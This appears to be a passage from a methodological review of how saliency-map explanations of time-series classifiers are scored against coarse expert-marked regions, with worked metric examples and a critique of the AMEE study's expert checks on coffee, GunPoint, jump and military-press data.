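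As with the spindles, part of the spread arises because the same observer's measurements vary. *Feasibility of 12-lead ECG reconstruction at rest and during adenosine stress perfusion*, on electrocardiography inside an MRI scanner, reports that the corresponding range for the duration of the QRS complex was 30 milliseconds wide when one observer measured twice and 41 milliseconds wide when two observers measured once each.

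Few databases allow this kind of check. *A wavelet-based ECG delineation algorithm for 32-bit integer online processing* notes that only eleven recordings in the QT Database were marked by two cardiologists, and that none of these double marks are for the P wave.

### Agreement between experts as a ceiling

On real data, agreement between experts is the practical replacement for the oracle. Suppose expert A marks time points 100 to 160 of a recording and expert B marks 110 to 180. The regions are 60 and 70 points long and share 50, so their Dice score is 2 × 50 / (60 + 70) = 0.77. A saliency map identical to A's region scores 1.00 against A's annotation and 0.77 against B's, and the difference comes entirely from the experts' disagreement. If experts typically agree at 0.77, a map that scores 0.74 may look mediocre out of 1, but it matches an expert about as well as another expert does.

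Engineers have long applied the same reasoning to programs that find the waves of a heartbeat, basing the accepted error tolerance on measurements of how far experts' marks differ.

An expert's score can serve as the ceiling only if the standard excludes that expert's marks. A would score 0.86 against a standard made of every point that A or B marked (100 to 180), and 0.91 against one made of only the points that both marked. Both scores are higher than the 0.77 A gets against B alone, because both standards depend on A's own marks. For this reason, Lacourse and colleagues scored each expert against a consensus of the other experts.

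Saporta and colleagues (2022) set the precedent by comparing saliency maps with radiologists' annotations of chest X-rays. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) reports that radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on images from Stanford Hospital, and that these outlines served as the standard. Three other radiologists annotated the same findings, and their score against the outlines was the human benchmark for the saliency maps. One measure was the hit rate, the share of findings for which the most representative point of a map, or of a radiologist's annotation, fell inside the outline.

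*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses this benchmark to test Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from an image network's internal values. On 520 findings, the radiologists' hit rate was 0.888. The maps reached 0.575 for one network, DenseNet-121, and 0.381 for another, ViT-B/16. The DenseNet-121 maps missed about 43% of the findings, but radiologists missed 11%, so only the difference of about 31 points counts against the maps.

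A human ceiling measured on one dataset doesn't transfer well to another. Over all annotated findings, the DenseNet-121 hit rate was 0.541 on the Stanford images and 0.327 on images from two hospitals in Vietnam. The radiologists' 0.888 was measured on the Stanford images, so we can't use it to tell how much of the drop is due to worse maps and how much to findings that are harder to pinpoint. For spindles, the human ceiling fell from 0.76 to 0.65 just because the sleepers were older.

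A map can also exceed the ceiling set by agreement between experts. In the example with experts A and B, a map that marks points 105 to 170 scores 0.88 against A and 0.89 against B. It agrees with each of them better than they agree with each other because its marks are a compromise between theirs. The same thing happens with real annotators. On the younger sleepers, the pooled marks of untrained people reached an F1 of about 0.8 against the experts' consensus, compared with 0.76 for the average expert. One detection program, designed to imitate expert marking, scored 0.72 over all 180 sleepers, the same as the experts' average.

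Scoring above the ceiling therefore doesn't show that a program has superhuman insight. Experts can also agree closely, which produces a high ceiling, without being right. Lacourse and colleagues call their spindles "true" only in the sense that many human experts agree on them. Programs also find bursts that people overlook, and it is unclear whether these are ordinary spindles, noise or something else of biological interest.

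## Scoring a saliency map against a coarsely marked region

Agreement between experts gives a rough ceiling for a saliency map's score. The score of a random explanation gives a floor, which is often well above zero and depends on the scoring formula and how much of the recording the expert region covers.

### The formulas

Suppose a recording has N time points, K of which lie in the marked region. The region then covers a share p = K/N of the recording. If the recording has several channels, N and K are the numbers of cells in the channel-by-time table instead.

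Precision, recall and F1 require a decision about which points a map marks, usually those with a weight above some threshold. If the map marks M points and H of them lie in the region, then

- precision = H/M,
- recall = H/K,
- F1 = 2H/(M + K).

The Dice score is also 2H/(M + K). F1 and Dice are therefore two names for the same number, as long as the scorer counts time points and not whole events. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the points that the map and the region share by the points that belong to either:

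IoU = H/(M + K − H) = F1/(2 − F1).

IoU and F1 always rank two maps the same way on a single recording, but their averages over several recordings can rank two sets of maps differently. Maps with an F1 of 1 on one recording and 0 on another average 0.50 on both scores, while maps with an F1 of 0.6 on both recordings average 0.60 on F1 but only 0.43 on IoU.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) avoids the choice of a threshold. The scorer lowers the threshold from the highest weight to the lowest, records precision and recall at each step, and computes

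AUC-PR = ∫₀¹ precision d(recall).

The simplest way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve is to take the precision at the threshold where the map first marks each of the region's K points, then average the K results. Baer and colleagues use the trapezoidal rule, which gives slightly different values.

Relevance mass is the share of the map's total weight that lies inside the region:

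mass = (sum of the weights in the region) / (sum of all weights).

Gumpfer and colleagues call this coverage and express it as a percentage. They add up the weights over all heartbeats and leads before dividing, so heartbeats with more total weight count more. If one heartbeat has 9 of its 10 units of weight in the region and another has none of its 2, the pooled coverage is 75%, while the average of the two heartbeats' coverages is 45%.

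Relevance rank is the share of the K points with the highest weights that lie in the region. The pointing game uses only the point with the highest weight, and scores 1 if it lies in the region and 0 otherwise. The average of this score over many recordings is the hit rate that the X-ray studies used.

In all of these scores, a higher weight means a more important point, so evaluators have to decide how to handle negative weights. Gumpfer and colleagues drop them. Dobiczek and colleagues tried dropping them, taking absolute values, and rescaling all the weights to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling can turn zero weights into high ones. Suppose a map has a weight of 0.2 throughout the region, −1 at a single point elsewhere, and 0 at every other point. Rescaling turns the zeros into 0.83, so a threshold of 0.5 selects the entire recording except for that one point.

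### Two maps of one recording

In a hypothetical recording of ten time points, an expert marks points 4 to 7. One explainer produces a peaked saliency map and another produces a broad one.

| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the region | | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Peaked map | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
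| Broad map | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the peaked map marks only point 5, and the broad map marks points 4 to 8.

| Score | Peaked map | Broad map |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1/1 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Recall | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| F1 or Dice | 2/5 = 0.40 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| IoU | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| AUC-PR | (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.4)/4 = 0.75 | (0.5 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.8)/4 = 0.68 |
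| Relevance mass | 1.5/2.0 = 0.75 | 3.0/5.0 = 0.60 |
| Relevance rank | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Pointing game | 1 | 0 |

The peaked map is better on precision, AUC-PR, relevance mass and the pointing game, and the broad map is better on the other four. The peaked map puts half of its weight on one point, which is in the right place, but gives little information about the rest of the region. The broad map follows the region well, except that its highest weight comes one point too late. The peaked map is therefore more useful for finding where to look first, and the broad map for judging how long the important part lasts. Reporting only one of these scores favors one kind of map over the other.

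### What a useless map scores

A random explanation with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 has about half of its weights above 0.5. It therefore marks about half of the recording and half of the region. As shares of the recording, the marked points are 0.5, the region is p, and their overlap is p/2, so

expected F1 = 2 · (p/2) / (0.5 + p) = p/(p + 0.5).

A map that marks everything has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This is always higher than the random explanation's expected score, although the map contains no information.

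| Score | Random explanation, threshold 0.5 | Everything marked with equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | p | p |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| F1 or Dice | p/(p + 0.5) | 2p/(1 + p) |
| IoU | p/(1 + p) | p |
| AUC-PR | about p | p |
| Relevance mass | p | p |
| Relevance rank | p | p, if chance breaks the ties |
| Pointing game | p | p, if chance breaks the ties |

In the ten-point example, p is 0.4, so the formula gives a random explanation an F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.40 for the peaked map. The random explanation scores higher because it marks about five points, while the peaked map marks only one. If a map marks a share q of the recording at random, its expected F1 is 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q. Marking one point in ten at random gives an expected F1 of 0.16, far below the peaked map's score. A fairer baseline than uniform random weights is therefore the map's own weights in shuffled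 order, which mark the same number of points.

The value for AUC-PR is only approximate because a random map scores above p on average, especially on short recordings. If a region point has the highest weight, it contributes a precision of 1, and unlucky orderings don't lower the score enough to offset this. With ten points and a region of four, the expected area in the simple version is 0.53, while p is 0.40. With 150 points and a region of 30, as in some of Baer and colleagues' recordings, it is 0.22, while p is 0.20.

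#### The random scores in the AMEE study

Nguyen and colleagues give the random explanation an F1 of 0.36 on all five SmallMiddle datasets and 0.21 on all five RareTime datasets. The formula gives 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for a region covering 30% of the recording, close to the SmallMiddle figure. It gives 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 for a region covering 10%, below the RareTime figure of 0.21. An F1 of 0.21 would fit a region of about 13%, or six to seven of the 50 points, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a region of five points.

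The cause of the mismatch is unclear. The planted region may be longer than described, or the experiment may have reused a single set of random weights for every recording. If those weights marked 24 points, including seven of the 15 in the SmallMiddle region and three of the five in the RareTime region, F1 would be 14/39 = 0.36 for SmallMiddle and 6/29 = 0.21 for RareTime. Both explanations are guesses that have not been checked against the released data and code.

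The difference matters for maps that score near chance. MrSEQL's own map has an F1 of 0.16 on RareTime CAR and RareTime NARMA, which is clearly worse than chance if chance is 0.21 but about equal to chance if it is 0.17.

A map that marks the entire recording would score 0.6/1.3 = 0.46 on the SmallMiddle datasets, but the study doesn't include this baseline. Five of the explainers' 40 scores on those datasets are above the random explanation's 0.36 but below 0.46. For example, LIME applied to MrSEQL scores 0.42 on SmallMiddle GaussianProcess.

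### Normalised coverage

Because chance coverage equals the region's share of the recording, raw coverage isn't comparable between regions of different sizes. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore rescale it:

normalised coverage = (Cov − chance)/(100 − chance) · 100%,

where Cov is the map's coverage and chance is the coverage of random weights, both in per cent. Chance level becomes 0%, and a map with all its weight in the region gets 100%.

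In the electrocardiogram study, chance coverage was 38.1% for the region that marks ischemia. One explainer's coverage was 63.8%, which gives a score of (63.8 − 38.1)/(100 − 38.1) = 25.7/61.9, or 41.5%. Another's was 4.6%, far below chance, which gives −33.5/61.9, or about −54%.

Negative values are harder to compare than positive ones. A map with no weight in the region scores −chance/(100 − chance), which is −62% for ischemia, where chance is 38.1%, but −47% for two other heart conditions in the study, where chance is 31.9%. A score of −54% is therefore close to the minimum for ischemia and impossible for the other two. This matters when researchers judge an explainer by its worst condition, as Gumpfer and colleagues do, because a map that misses the region completely scores lower when the region is large.

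Baer and colleagues apply the same rescaling to AUC-PR, using (AUC-PR − p)/(1 − p). An AUC-PR of 0.60 becomes 0.50 for a region covering 20% of the recording and 0.33 for one covering 40%. On their 150-point recordings, a random map would score about 0.03 instead of exactly 0 for the shorter regions, because of the small advantage described above.

### What coarse regions do to the scores

An expert who says that a stumble shows at the end of a jump is claiming that the important points lie somewhere in that stretch, not that every point in it is important. Precision, relevance mass and the pointing game test the expert's claim. Recall, F1, Dice and IoU test the stronger claim that the whole stretch matters, which is reasonable for an exact mask but often not for a coarse region.

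#### Wide regions hide differences

In the invented jump described at the start, the stumble was at points 430–480 of 500, and the biomechanist marked points 400–500. A map that highlights points 430–480 has all its weight in the expert region. So does a map that highlights only points 400–429 and misses the stumble. Both get perfect scores on precision, relevance mass and the pointing game.

Something similar happens with real heartbeats. For bundle branch blocks, Gumpfer and colleagues use the whole QRS complex as the marked region. Some explainers put nearly all their weight on the highest point of the complex and others spread it along the complex, but their coverage scores differ little.

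Very wide regions also leave little room for a map to score above chance. If the region covers 80% of the recording, random weights already give a relevance mass of 0.80. Normalising rescales the remaining 0.20 to the full scale, but it also multiplies random variation by five.

#### Sharp maps lose recall

The map that marks the stumble exactly has a precision of 1 against the biomechanist's region, but it covers only 51 of the region's 101 points, so its F1 is 102/152 = 0.67. A map that marks every point from 380 to 500 has an F1 of 202/222 = 0.91, although more than half of those points fall outside the stumble.

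The loss is easiest to calculate with IoU. If a map marks a fraction f of the region and nothing outside it, its IoU is f. A map that marks everything has an IoU of p, and a random explanation has an expected IoU of about p/(1 + p). A sharp, correct map therefore scores below the mark-everything map when f is less than p, and below the random explanation when f is less than p/(1 + p). The faithful map of the three-point classifier scored so badly on SmallMiddle because f was 0.20, which is less than the p/(1 + p) of 0.23.

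#### Short regions suffer most from misplaced boundaries

A shift of a given size lowers Dice more for a short region than for a long one, and it lowers IoU even more than Dice. If a map and a region both have length L and one begins d later than the other, IoU is (L − d)/(L + d). With a shift of 20 time points, Dice is 0.80 and IoU is 0.67 for a region of 100 points, but they are 0.50 and 0.33 for a region of 40. When classes have regions of different lengths, an explainer can score lower on one class only because that class has a shorter region.

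#### Tuned thresholds inflate overlap

Lowering the threshold always raises a random map's expected F1, and at the lowest threshold the map marks everything. A researcher who tries every threshold and keeps the best one will therefore get at least 2p/(1 + p), even from a useless map. This mark-everything score is the relevant baseline for a tuned F1, rather than the score of a random map at a threshold of one half.

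The gain can be large for a single recording. In the ten-point example, lowering the threshold so that the peaked map also marks point 6 raises that map's F1 from 0.40 to 0.67. The broad map stays at 0.89 because 0.5 was already a good threshold for it.

Dobiczek and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, combined with four explainers and three ways of handling negative weights. That makes about 1,200 combinations for each kind of map they compared. They kept the combination with the highest average Dice on 20 annotated cases and reported its score on those same cases. They resampled the cases to get confidence intervals only after choosing the combination, so the intervals don't include the uncertainty of that choice.

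Dobiczek and colleagues' best average Dice score was 0.56. A map that marked the whole signal would reach that score if the experts' regions covered about 39% of it. Without the actual coverage or the score of a mark-everything baseline, readers can't tell how much the maps add. They do note the risk that, when the best threshold is near zero, the map effectively treats the whole signal as relevant.

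They also scored maps only within the leads that the experts had named. This keeps unannotated leads from distorting the result, but it raises the score a map can get by marking everything. If an expert marks a quarter of the recording's duration in two of 12 leads, a map that marks everything gets a Dice score of 0.40 within those two leads and 0.08 over all 12. Highlighting the wrong lead also doesn't lower a map's score.

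### Remedies

Tolerance margins reduce the effect of imprecise boundaries. The scorer can widen the region slightly, or leave out a band around each boundary so that points in the band count neither for nor against the map. The scorer should base the margin on measured disagreement between experts and set it before looking at any maps. Margins work poorly for very short regions. If a region lasts 25 milliseconds, leaving out 10 milliseconds on each side of both boundaries leaves only 5 milliseconds to score. Widening the region by 10 milliseconds at each end avoids this but nearly doubles its length, which raises a random explanation's F1 from 0.11 to 0.18 in a 400-millisecond recording.

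Moving the boundaries and scoring again shows whether a result depends on exactly where the expert drew them. Chance level has to be recalculated each time. If a region covers 190 of 500 time steps and the scorer widens it by 20 steps at each end, chance coverage rises from 38% to 46%. Gumpfer and colleagues made this correction when they widened and narrowed their regions, and the explainer with the best score in its worst condition stayed first with every version. They did not slide whole regions along the recording, which would test for an expert marking a region of the right length too early or too late.

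Every table of scores should include a map that marks everything and a random map, preferably made by shuffling each explainer's own map. Gumpfer and colleagues add a useful third baseline, the recording itself, with each point weighted by the size of the signal there. For right bundle branch block, this baseline's coverage was 60.7%, compared with 31.9% for random weights. An explainer can therefore score far above chance by highlighting the tallest part of the heartbeat, even if its map reflects nothing about the classifier.

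If a score needs a threshold, the researcher should choose it on recordings other than the ones being scored. With only 20 annotated cases, one option is to choose the threshold on 19, score the remaining case, and repeat until each case has been scored once. The researcher should choose the explainer and how to treat negative weights in the same way.

Scores based on ranks, such as AUC-PR and relevance rank, avoid the threshold. They depend only on the order of the weights, so a few very high weights can't push the rest of the region below a cutoff. But they penalise a sharp map that gives zero weight to most of the region, because those points rank no higher than points outside it.

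Tied weights cause a further problem for maps that SHAP produces from slices, since all points in a slice have the same weight. If each slice has 50 points and the region has 75, the top 75 points consist of one slice and half of another, and the score may depend on which half the software takes. Averaging the score over random orders of the tied points removes this dependence.

The pointing game suits coarse regions because it checks only whether the highest weight falls in the marked region. But it gives one yes or no per recording, so it needs many recordings. If the regions cover 30% of each recording, a random map will hit them in six of 20 recordings on average, and in ten or more about 5% of the time. A hit rate of 50% on 20 recordings is only weak evidence that an explainer is better than chance.

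## Checks against expert knowledge on jumps, gestures, exercises and coffee spectra

Nguyen and colleagues ran AMEE on 15 real datasets. For three of them, an expert had indicated roughly where the classes differ: infrared spectra of coffee, the GunPoint hand movements, and the countermovement jumps. AMEE ranks maps by how much accuracy the referee classifiers lose when it overwrites the marked points. It never uses the expert regions, so if its top-ranked maps fall inside them, that is some evidence that the ranking is sound.

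All five candidate classifiers were at least 91% accurate on each of the three datasets, so all five served as referees. The table gives the explanation power of each map.

| Explanation | Coffee | GunPoint | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on MrSEQL | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| SHAP on ROCKET | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| MrSEQL's own map | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| LIME on MrSEQL | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| LIME on ROCKET | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
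| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Ridge weights | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The comparison with the experts was much rougher than these scores. Nguyen and colleagues drew the maps over selected example recordings and judged by eye whether the maps highlighted the right parts. They mainly discuss the three best-ranked maps for each dataset and one or two of the worst. They did not calculate how much of a map's weight fell inside a region, although they had calculated F1 scores on the synthetic data.

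They also did not enter the expert region into AMEE as a separate map, with a weight of 1 inside the region and 0 outside. That would have shown whether overwriting the expert region lowers the referees' accuracy more than overwriting the points the explainers mark, as overwriting the oracle's points usually did.

### Coffee spectra

Briandet, Kemsley and Wilson published the coffee data in 1996. They used infrared spectroscopy, which measures how strongly a sample absorbs infrared light at each wavelength, to tell Arabica instant coffee from Robusta. The horizontal axis of each recording is wavelength, not time, but classifiers and explainers treat the 286 points like a time series. A substance absorbs light at the same wavelengths in every sample, so the same region can be used for all the spectra, which isn't true of the jumps.

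Arabica contains less caffeine and less chlorogenic acid than Robusta. Based on the 1996 paper, Nguyen and colleagues take points 150 to 240, which reflect chlorogenic acid, as the main region where the two coffees differ. Points 40 to 75, which reflect caffeine, differ less. Both regions are approximate.

AMEE ranked SHAP on ROCKET first, and this explanation marked the last peak of the spectrum, which lies in the chlorogenic acid region. SHAP on MrSEQL and MrSEQL's own map ranked second and third, and both marked a different part of the spectrum that also reflects chlorogenic acid. GradientSHAP ranked last and marked only very small, scattered pieces. The ranking therefore fits the chemistry, at least at the top and bottom.

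The regions are wide, though. The main one covers 91 of the spectrum's 286 points (32%), and the caffeine region covers another 36 (13%). Together they cover 44%, so a map whose highest weight falls at a random point has a 44% chance of a hit. Against the two regions combined, a random explanation with a threshold of one half would have an expected F1 of 0.47, and a map that marks the whole spectrum would get 0.62. The main region is also so wide that explainers can mark different peaks and all count as correct, as the three best-ranked maps did.

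A later paper from another group provides some independent support. In *L2GTX*, Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks on the coffee data, and both classified every test spectrum correctly. Their method describes a class by its important events, such as a rising stretch or a local peak. It alters pieces of a recording, fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the events that remain, then merges similar events from many recordings. For both networks, the important events fell between points 210 and 240, inside the chlorogenic acid region.

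A randomly placed stretch of 31 points would fall entirely inside the main region about 24% of the time, so this match could be luck. But Mekonnen and colleagues were not looking for it, since they compared their result with literature on the heights of peaks and valleys in coffee spectra, not with the chlorogenic acid region. The linear models behind their explanations accounted for only about 68% of the variation in one network's output and 61% in the other's.

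### Drawing a gun and pointing a finger

GunPoint comes from video of two actors, and each recording follows the hand for 150 time points. The curve rises steeply as the hand comes up to shoulder level, levels off while the actor points, and falls as the hand returns.

According to the dataset's 2004 description, reaching into the holster for the gun produces a small difference between the classes just before the plateau. Nguyen and colleagues use that stretch as the expert region but don't give its start or end point.

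AMEE ranked Integrated Gradients first, followed by SHAP on MrSEQL and MrSEQL's own map. LIME on ROCKET came last, and Nguyen and colleagues report that its map marked the wrong area and missed all the salient parts. LIME is more likely than ROCKET to have caused the poor map, because ROCKET classified 100% of the test recordings correctly and SHAP on ROCKET scored 0.84.

The random explanation scored 0.81 and beat four of the eight explainers: LIME on MrSEQL, GradientSHAP, the ridge weights and LIME on ROCKET. Its score is high partly because LIME on ROCKET did so badly that the other eight maps all fall between 0.56 and 1.00. Leaving out that map and rescaling the rest to fill the full range lowers the random explanation's score to about 0.57, but it still ranks fifth. The 0.57 is approximate because AMEE also rescales the results for each referee.

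Nguyen and colleagues recommend discarding any explainer that does worse than random. On GunPoint, that would remove half the explainers, including LIME on MrSEQL, which missed the cutoff by only 0.04. Without a measure of spread, we can't tell whether that gap is real.

The expert region also leaves out the dip that an empty hand makes at the end of the movement. In 2019, Le Nguyen and colleagues presented MrSEQL's map for this dataset, which highlighted both the bump at the start and the dip at the end, and they described both as differences between the classes. Under the narrower 2023 region, the marks on the dip would count as errors. Having the same evidence in two places also makes perturbation harder to interpret, because perturbing only the draw, as a map might indicate, leaves the dip for the referees to use, while perturbing the points marked by a random map damages some of each.

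### Jumps

For the jumps, the expert region depends on the class. In normal and bent-leg jumps, it is the middle of the recording, when the athlete is in the air. The curve there is flat in a normal jump and has a hump if the legs bend. In stumbles, the region is the end, where a bad landing causes a very high, sharp peak. These regions also have no exact time points.

The three best-ranked maps were SHAP, LIME and the classifier's own map, all from MrSEQL. According to Nguyen and colleagues, all three highlighted the expert's region for each class. Integrated Gradients came last and highlighted the wrong regions. This is the study's closest match between AMEE and an expert, and the case the paper presents in most detail.

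The expert region for normal jumps is questionable, however. A jump is normal only if the legs stay straight and the landing is clean. A flat middle of the recording rules out bent legs but not a stumble, so a classifier also needs the end to recognize a normal jump reliably. A faithful map of such a classifier would mark both parts, and the marks at the end would fall outside the expert region. Each of the other two classes can be identified from a single fault in one place.

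#### A referee that preferred the random explanation

Nguyen and colleagues also ran AMEE on the jumps with one referee at a time. With ResNet alone, which was 92% accurate, the random explanation ranked first by a wide margin. With all five referees, its score fell to 0.24, below six of the eight explainers. They conclude that a single referee can be badly wrong about explanations even when it classifies accurately, and that a committee reduces this risk.

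The committee's ranking is certainly more plausible. Nguyen and colleagues call ResNet's ranking wrong because the MrSEQL maps match the expert, but a map can do that without showing what ResNet uses. ResNet may rely on other parts of the jump. If so, its ranking is correct for ResNet but a poor guide to the data, and averaging it with the rankings from four other referees hides the disagreement without explaining it.

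The result is worse for the two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. They explain a ResNet, so a test that uses a ResNet should favour them if any test does. But overwriting random points reduced the ResNet's accuracy more than overwriting the points that either method marked. Either the maps describe the network poorly, or the overwritten jumps differ so much from the training data that the loss of accuracy is a poor measure of which points matter. Training the network on partly overwritten recordings, as Turbé and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these explanations.

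MrSEQL, ROCKET and ResNet each served as a referee for maps of itself, so all three families of maps shared any advantage this gave. But WEASEL 2.0, another referee, also classifies recordings by the symbolic patterns they contain, as MrSEQL does. If the two respond to similar parts of a jump, the MrSEQL maps had an advantage with two of the five referees.

### Whether the expert saw the maps first

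An expert region is an independent check only if the expert chose it without seeing the maps. The coffee regions meet this condition because they come from the 1996 paper, which predates all of these maps. The GunPoint region comes from the dataset's makers, although Nguyen and colleagues had to translate a description of a movement into a section of the curve.

The jump regions are harder to assess. Nguyen and colleagues attribute them to the domain experts who recorded the data and cite *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations*. That paper also introduced MrSEQL, so the same team supplied the reference regions and built the explainer.

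The 2019 paper reports that an expert in jump biomechanics considered how interpretable each classifier was, but it does not report any regions that the expert marked in advance. The maps it shows for the jumps come from its own method, MrSEQL, and the expert's comments on where the classes differ are about those maps. For example, the expert commented that the map highlighted the exact portion where the legs bend. There is therefore no evidence that the expert named the regions before seeing the maps, and the account suggests that the expert saw the maps first.

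This may not matter much for regions as coarse as "middle" and "end". The volunteers bent their legs or stumbled on instruction, and it is clear from the class names that one fault happens in flight and the other on landing. Anyone who had read the instructions could have named the same regions without seeing a map or a recording.

The details are more concerning, because MrSEQL's maps may have matched expert knowledge that an earlier MrSEQL map helped to shape. In 2019, MrSEQL's map marked a difference in the first landing spike of a stumble that was new to the expert. In 2023, the expert knowledge for stumbles includes a very high, sharp peak caused by the bad landing. It isn't clear from the two papers whether these are the same spike.

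This weakens the claim that AMEE's ranking agrees with independent knowledge, but it does not affect the ranking itself, which does not depend on the expert. SHAP on ROCKET also scored 0.84 on the jumps, so AMEE did not favour only the maps that the expert had praised.

The choice of datasets may have mattered as much as the order of events. Coffee, GunPoint and the jumps are the three datasets that Le Nguyen and colleagues used in 2019 to illustrate MrSEQL's maps. In AMEE, MrSEQL's map came third on all three, with an average explanation power of 0.84. On the other 12 datasets it averaged 0.18, compared with 0.37 for the random explanation, and it came last on five of them. Scores from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but this gap is large enough to take seriously.

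One likely reason is that people choose examples and annotate regions where the difference between the classes is easy to see and confined to one place. A method that looks for short patterns should do well on such data. The expert checks would then provide little evidence about how well AMEE works on the harder datasets, where nobody has annotated a region.

In the group's later work, as in the jump study, experts judged the results after the explainer had run. *Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* (2025), a doctoral thesis on AMEE, describes case studies with motion sensors and video in which domain experts validated the results. An expert who validates a finished result knows what the answer is supposed to be, so a cleaner test would have a new expert mark raw recordings before anyone ran an explainer on them.

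### The random explanation on all 15 datasets

GunPoint was typical of the real datasets. The random explanation beat at least one explainer on 12 of the 15 and won 43 of the 120 comparisons with individual explainers. It came last on the other three real datasets, including Coffee, whereas it had come last on all ten synthetic datasets.

Some of these explainers are probably just bad on this data, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest. The pattern of the marked points may also be a reason. A random map scatters its points, so overwriting them puts spikes all over a smooth curve such as a hand movement, which may confuse a classifier regardless of where the real difference lies. A map that marks one continuous stretch leaves the rest of the curve intact. Most of the synthetic backgrounds are already noisy, so a few more spikes would do less harm there.

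This can't be the whole explanation, because SHAP gives whole slices the same weight and still came first on 11 of the 15 datasets, seven times with ROCKET and four times with MrSEQL. A second random baseline that marks continuous blocks would be an easy test. If an explainer beats scattered random points but not random blocks, it has probably not found anything.

### Which channels matter

Serramazza and colleagues kept the three axes of the jumps separate, so they could use a different kind of expert knowledge, namely which channels matter most. They added a second human-movement dataset, with eight channels, and say they chose this field because they could rely on domain expertise.

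In the military press, a person pushes a weight from the shoulders to above the head. Fifty-six people each did ten correct repetitions and ten with each of three deliberate errors: an asymmetrical lift, a reduced range of movement and an arched back. OpenPose software located 25 body parts in video of the lifts. Serramazza and colleagues kept only the vertical positions of the left and right elbows, wrists, shoulders and hips. The dataset has 2,053 repetitions with 161 time points each.

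The experts had named the y axis for the jumps. For the military press, they ranked the elbows first, then the wrists, shoulders and hips. They also said that the elbows and wrists together are enough for high accuracy but that no single channel is.

The study compared SHAP on ROCKET with dCAM, a method made for neural networks with several input channels. dCAM presents the channels to the network in many orders and measures how the activation linked to each time point varies with the order. For AMEE, Serramazza and colleagues joined the channels end to end and used MrSEQL, ROCKET and WEASEL 2.0 as referees.

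| Explanation | Jumps, three axes | Military press |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on ROCKET, channels joined | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SHAP on ROCKET, one classifier per channel | 0.05 | not included |
| dCAM | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Ridge weights | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.99 | 0.07 |

SHAP was clearly the best method on the military press. On the jumps, its AMEE score was only 0.01 above that of the random explanation, which is no reason to prefer SHAP's map to random weights. Every other map scored far below random. Serramazza and colleagues suggest that the quiet stretches after the jump make these recordings noisy.

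SHAP was also much slower than dCAM, taking about seven hours instead of 30 seconds on the jumps and 24 hours instead of 15 minutes on the military press. SHAP's running time was the main reason for using only two real datasets.

#### Channel rankings for the jumps

To compare the maps with the experts, Serramazza and colleagues averaged each map over time and over all recordings, which gives one weight per channel. For the jumps, both SHAP and dCAM ranked the y axis first, as the experts did. This agreement is weak evidence because there are only three channels. SHAP also gave the y axis only slightly more weight (1.00) than the z axis (0.85) and the x axis (0.83), so the y axis got 37% of the total weight, compared with 33% under an even split.

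Averages can also hide differences between explanations of a single recording. For one normal jump, SHAP's map concentrated on the y axis and dCAM's on the x axis. For one jump with bent legs, both maps concentrated on the y axis, but SHAP marked a small peak near time point 200, while dCAM marked the start of the higher peak that follows. Checking only the channels would give both maps of the bent-leg jump the same score.

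#### Channel rankings for the military press

The military press separates the explainers better. The table gives the values for the left and right sides of the body. The accuracy column is for ROCKET when it is given only that channel, and the weights are scaled so that each explainer's highest is 1.00.

| Body part, in the experts' order | Accuracy of one channel | SHAP weight | dCAM weight |
|---|---|---|---|
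| Elbows | 0.60, 0.59 | 0.93, 0.86 | 0.53, 0.54 |
| Wrists | 0.57, 0.58 | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| Shoulders | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Hips | 0.39, 0.36 | 0.76, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.99 |

SHAP's order matches the experts' except that it ranks wrists above elbows, and its rank correlation with their order is 0.8. The swap hardly counts as an error, because single-channel accuracy differs by only one to three percentage points between wrists and elbows, about what chance would produce on 601 test repetitions. dCAM ranks the hips first, although the experts rank them last, and its correlation with the experts' order is −0.4.

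With only four body parts, a random order has a one in six chance of matching the experts at least as well as SHAP did. SHAP's weights are again nearly uniform. The elbows and wrists make up half of the channels and get 54% of the weight. SHAP puts the channels in a sensible order, but a reader of one of its maps might not notice that some channels get more weight than others.

The experts' order may not be fully independent of the classifiers. It matches the order of the single-channel accuracies, and the statement that elbows and wrists are enough for high accuracy is about classifier performance, which the experts are unlikely to have learned from watching people lift weights. Serramazza and colleagues present their experiments as documenting what the experts said. If the experts had already seen results like these, part of their agreement with SHAP is agreement between ROCKET classifiers,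 since SHAP's map also explains a ROCKET classifier.

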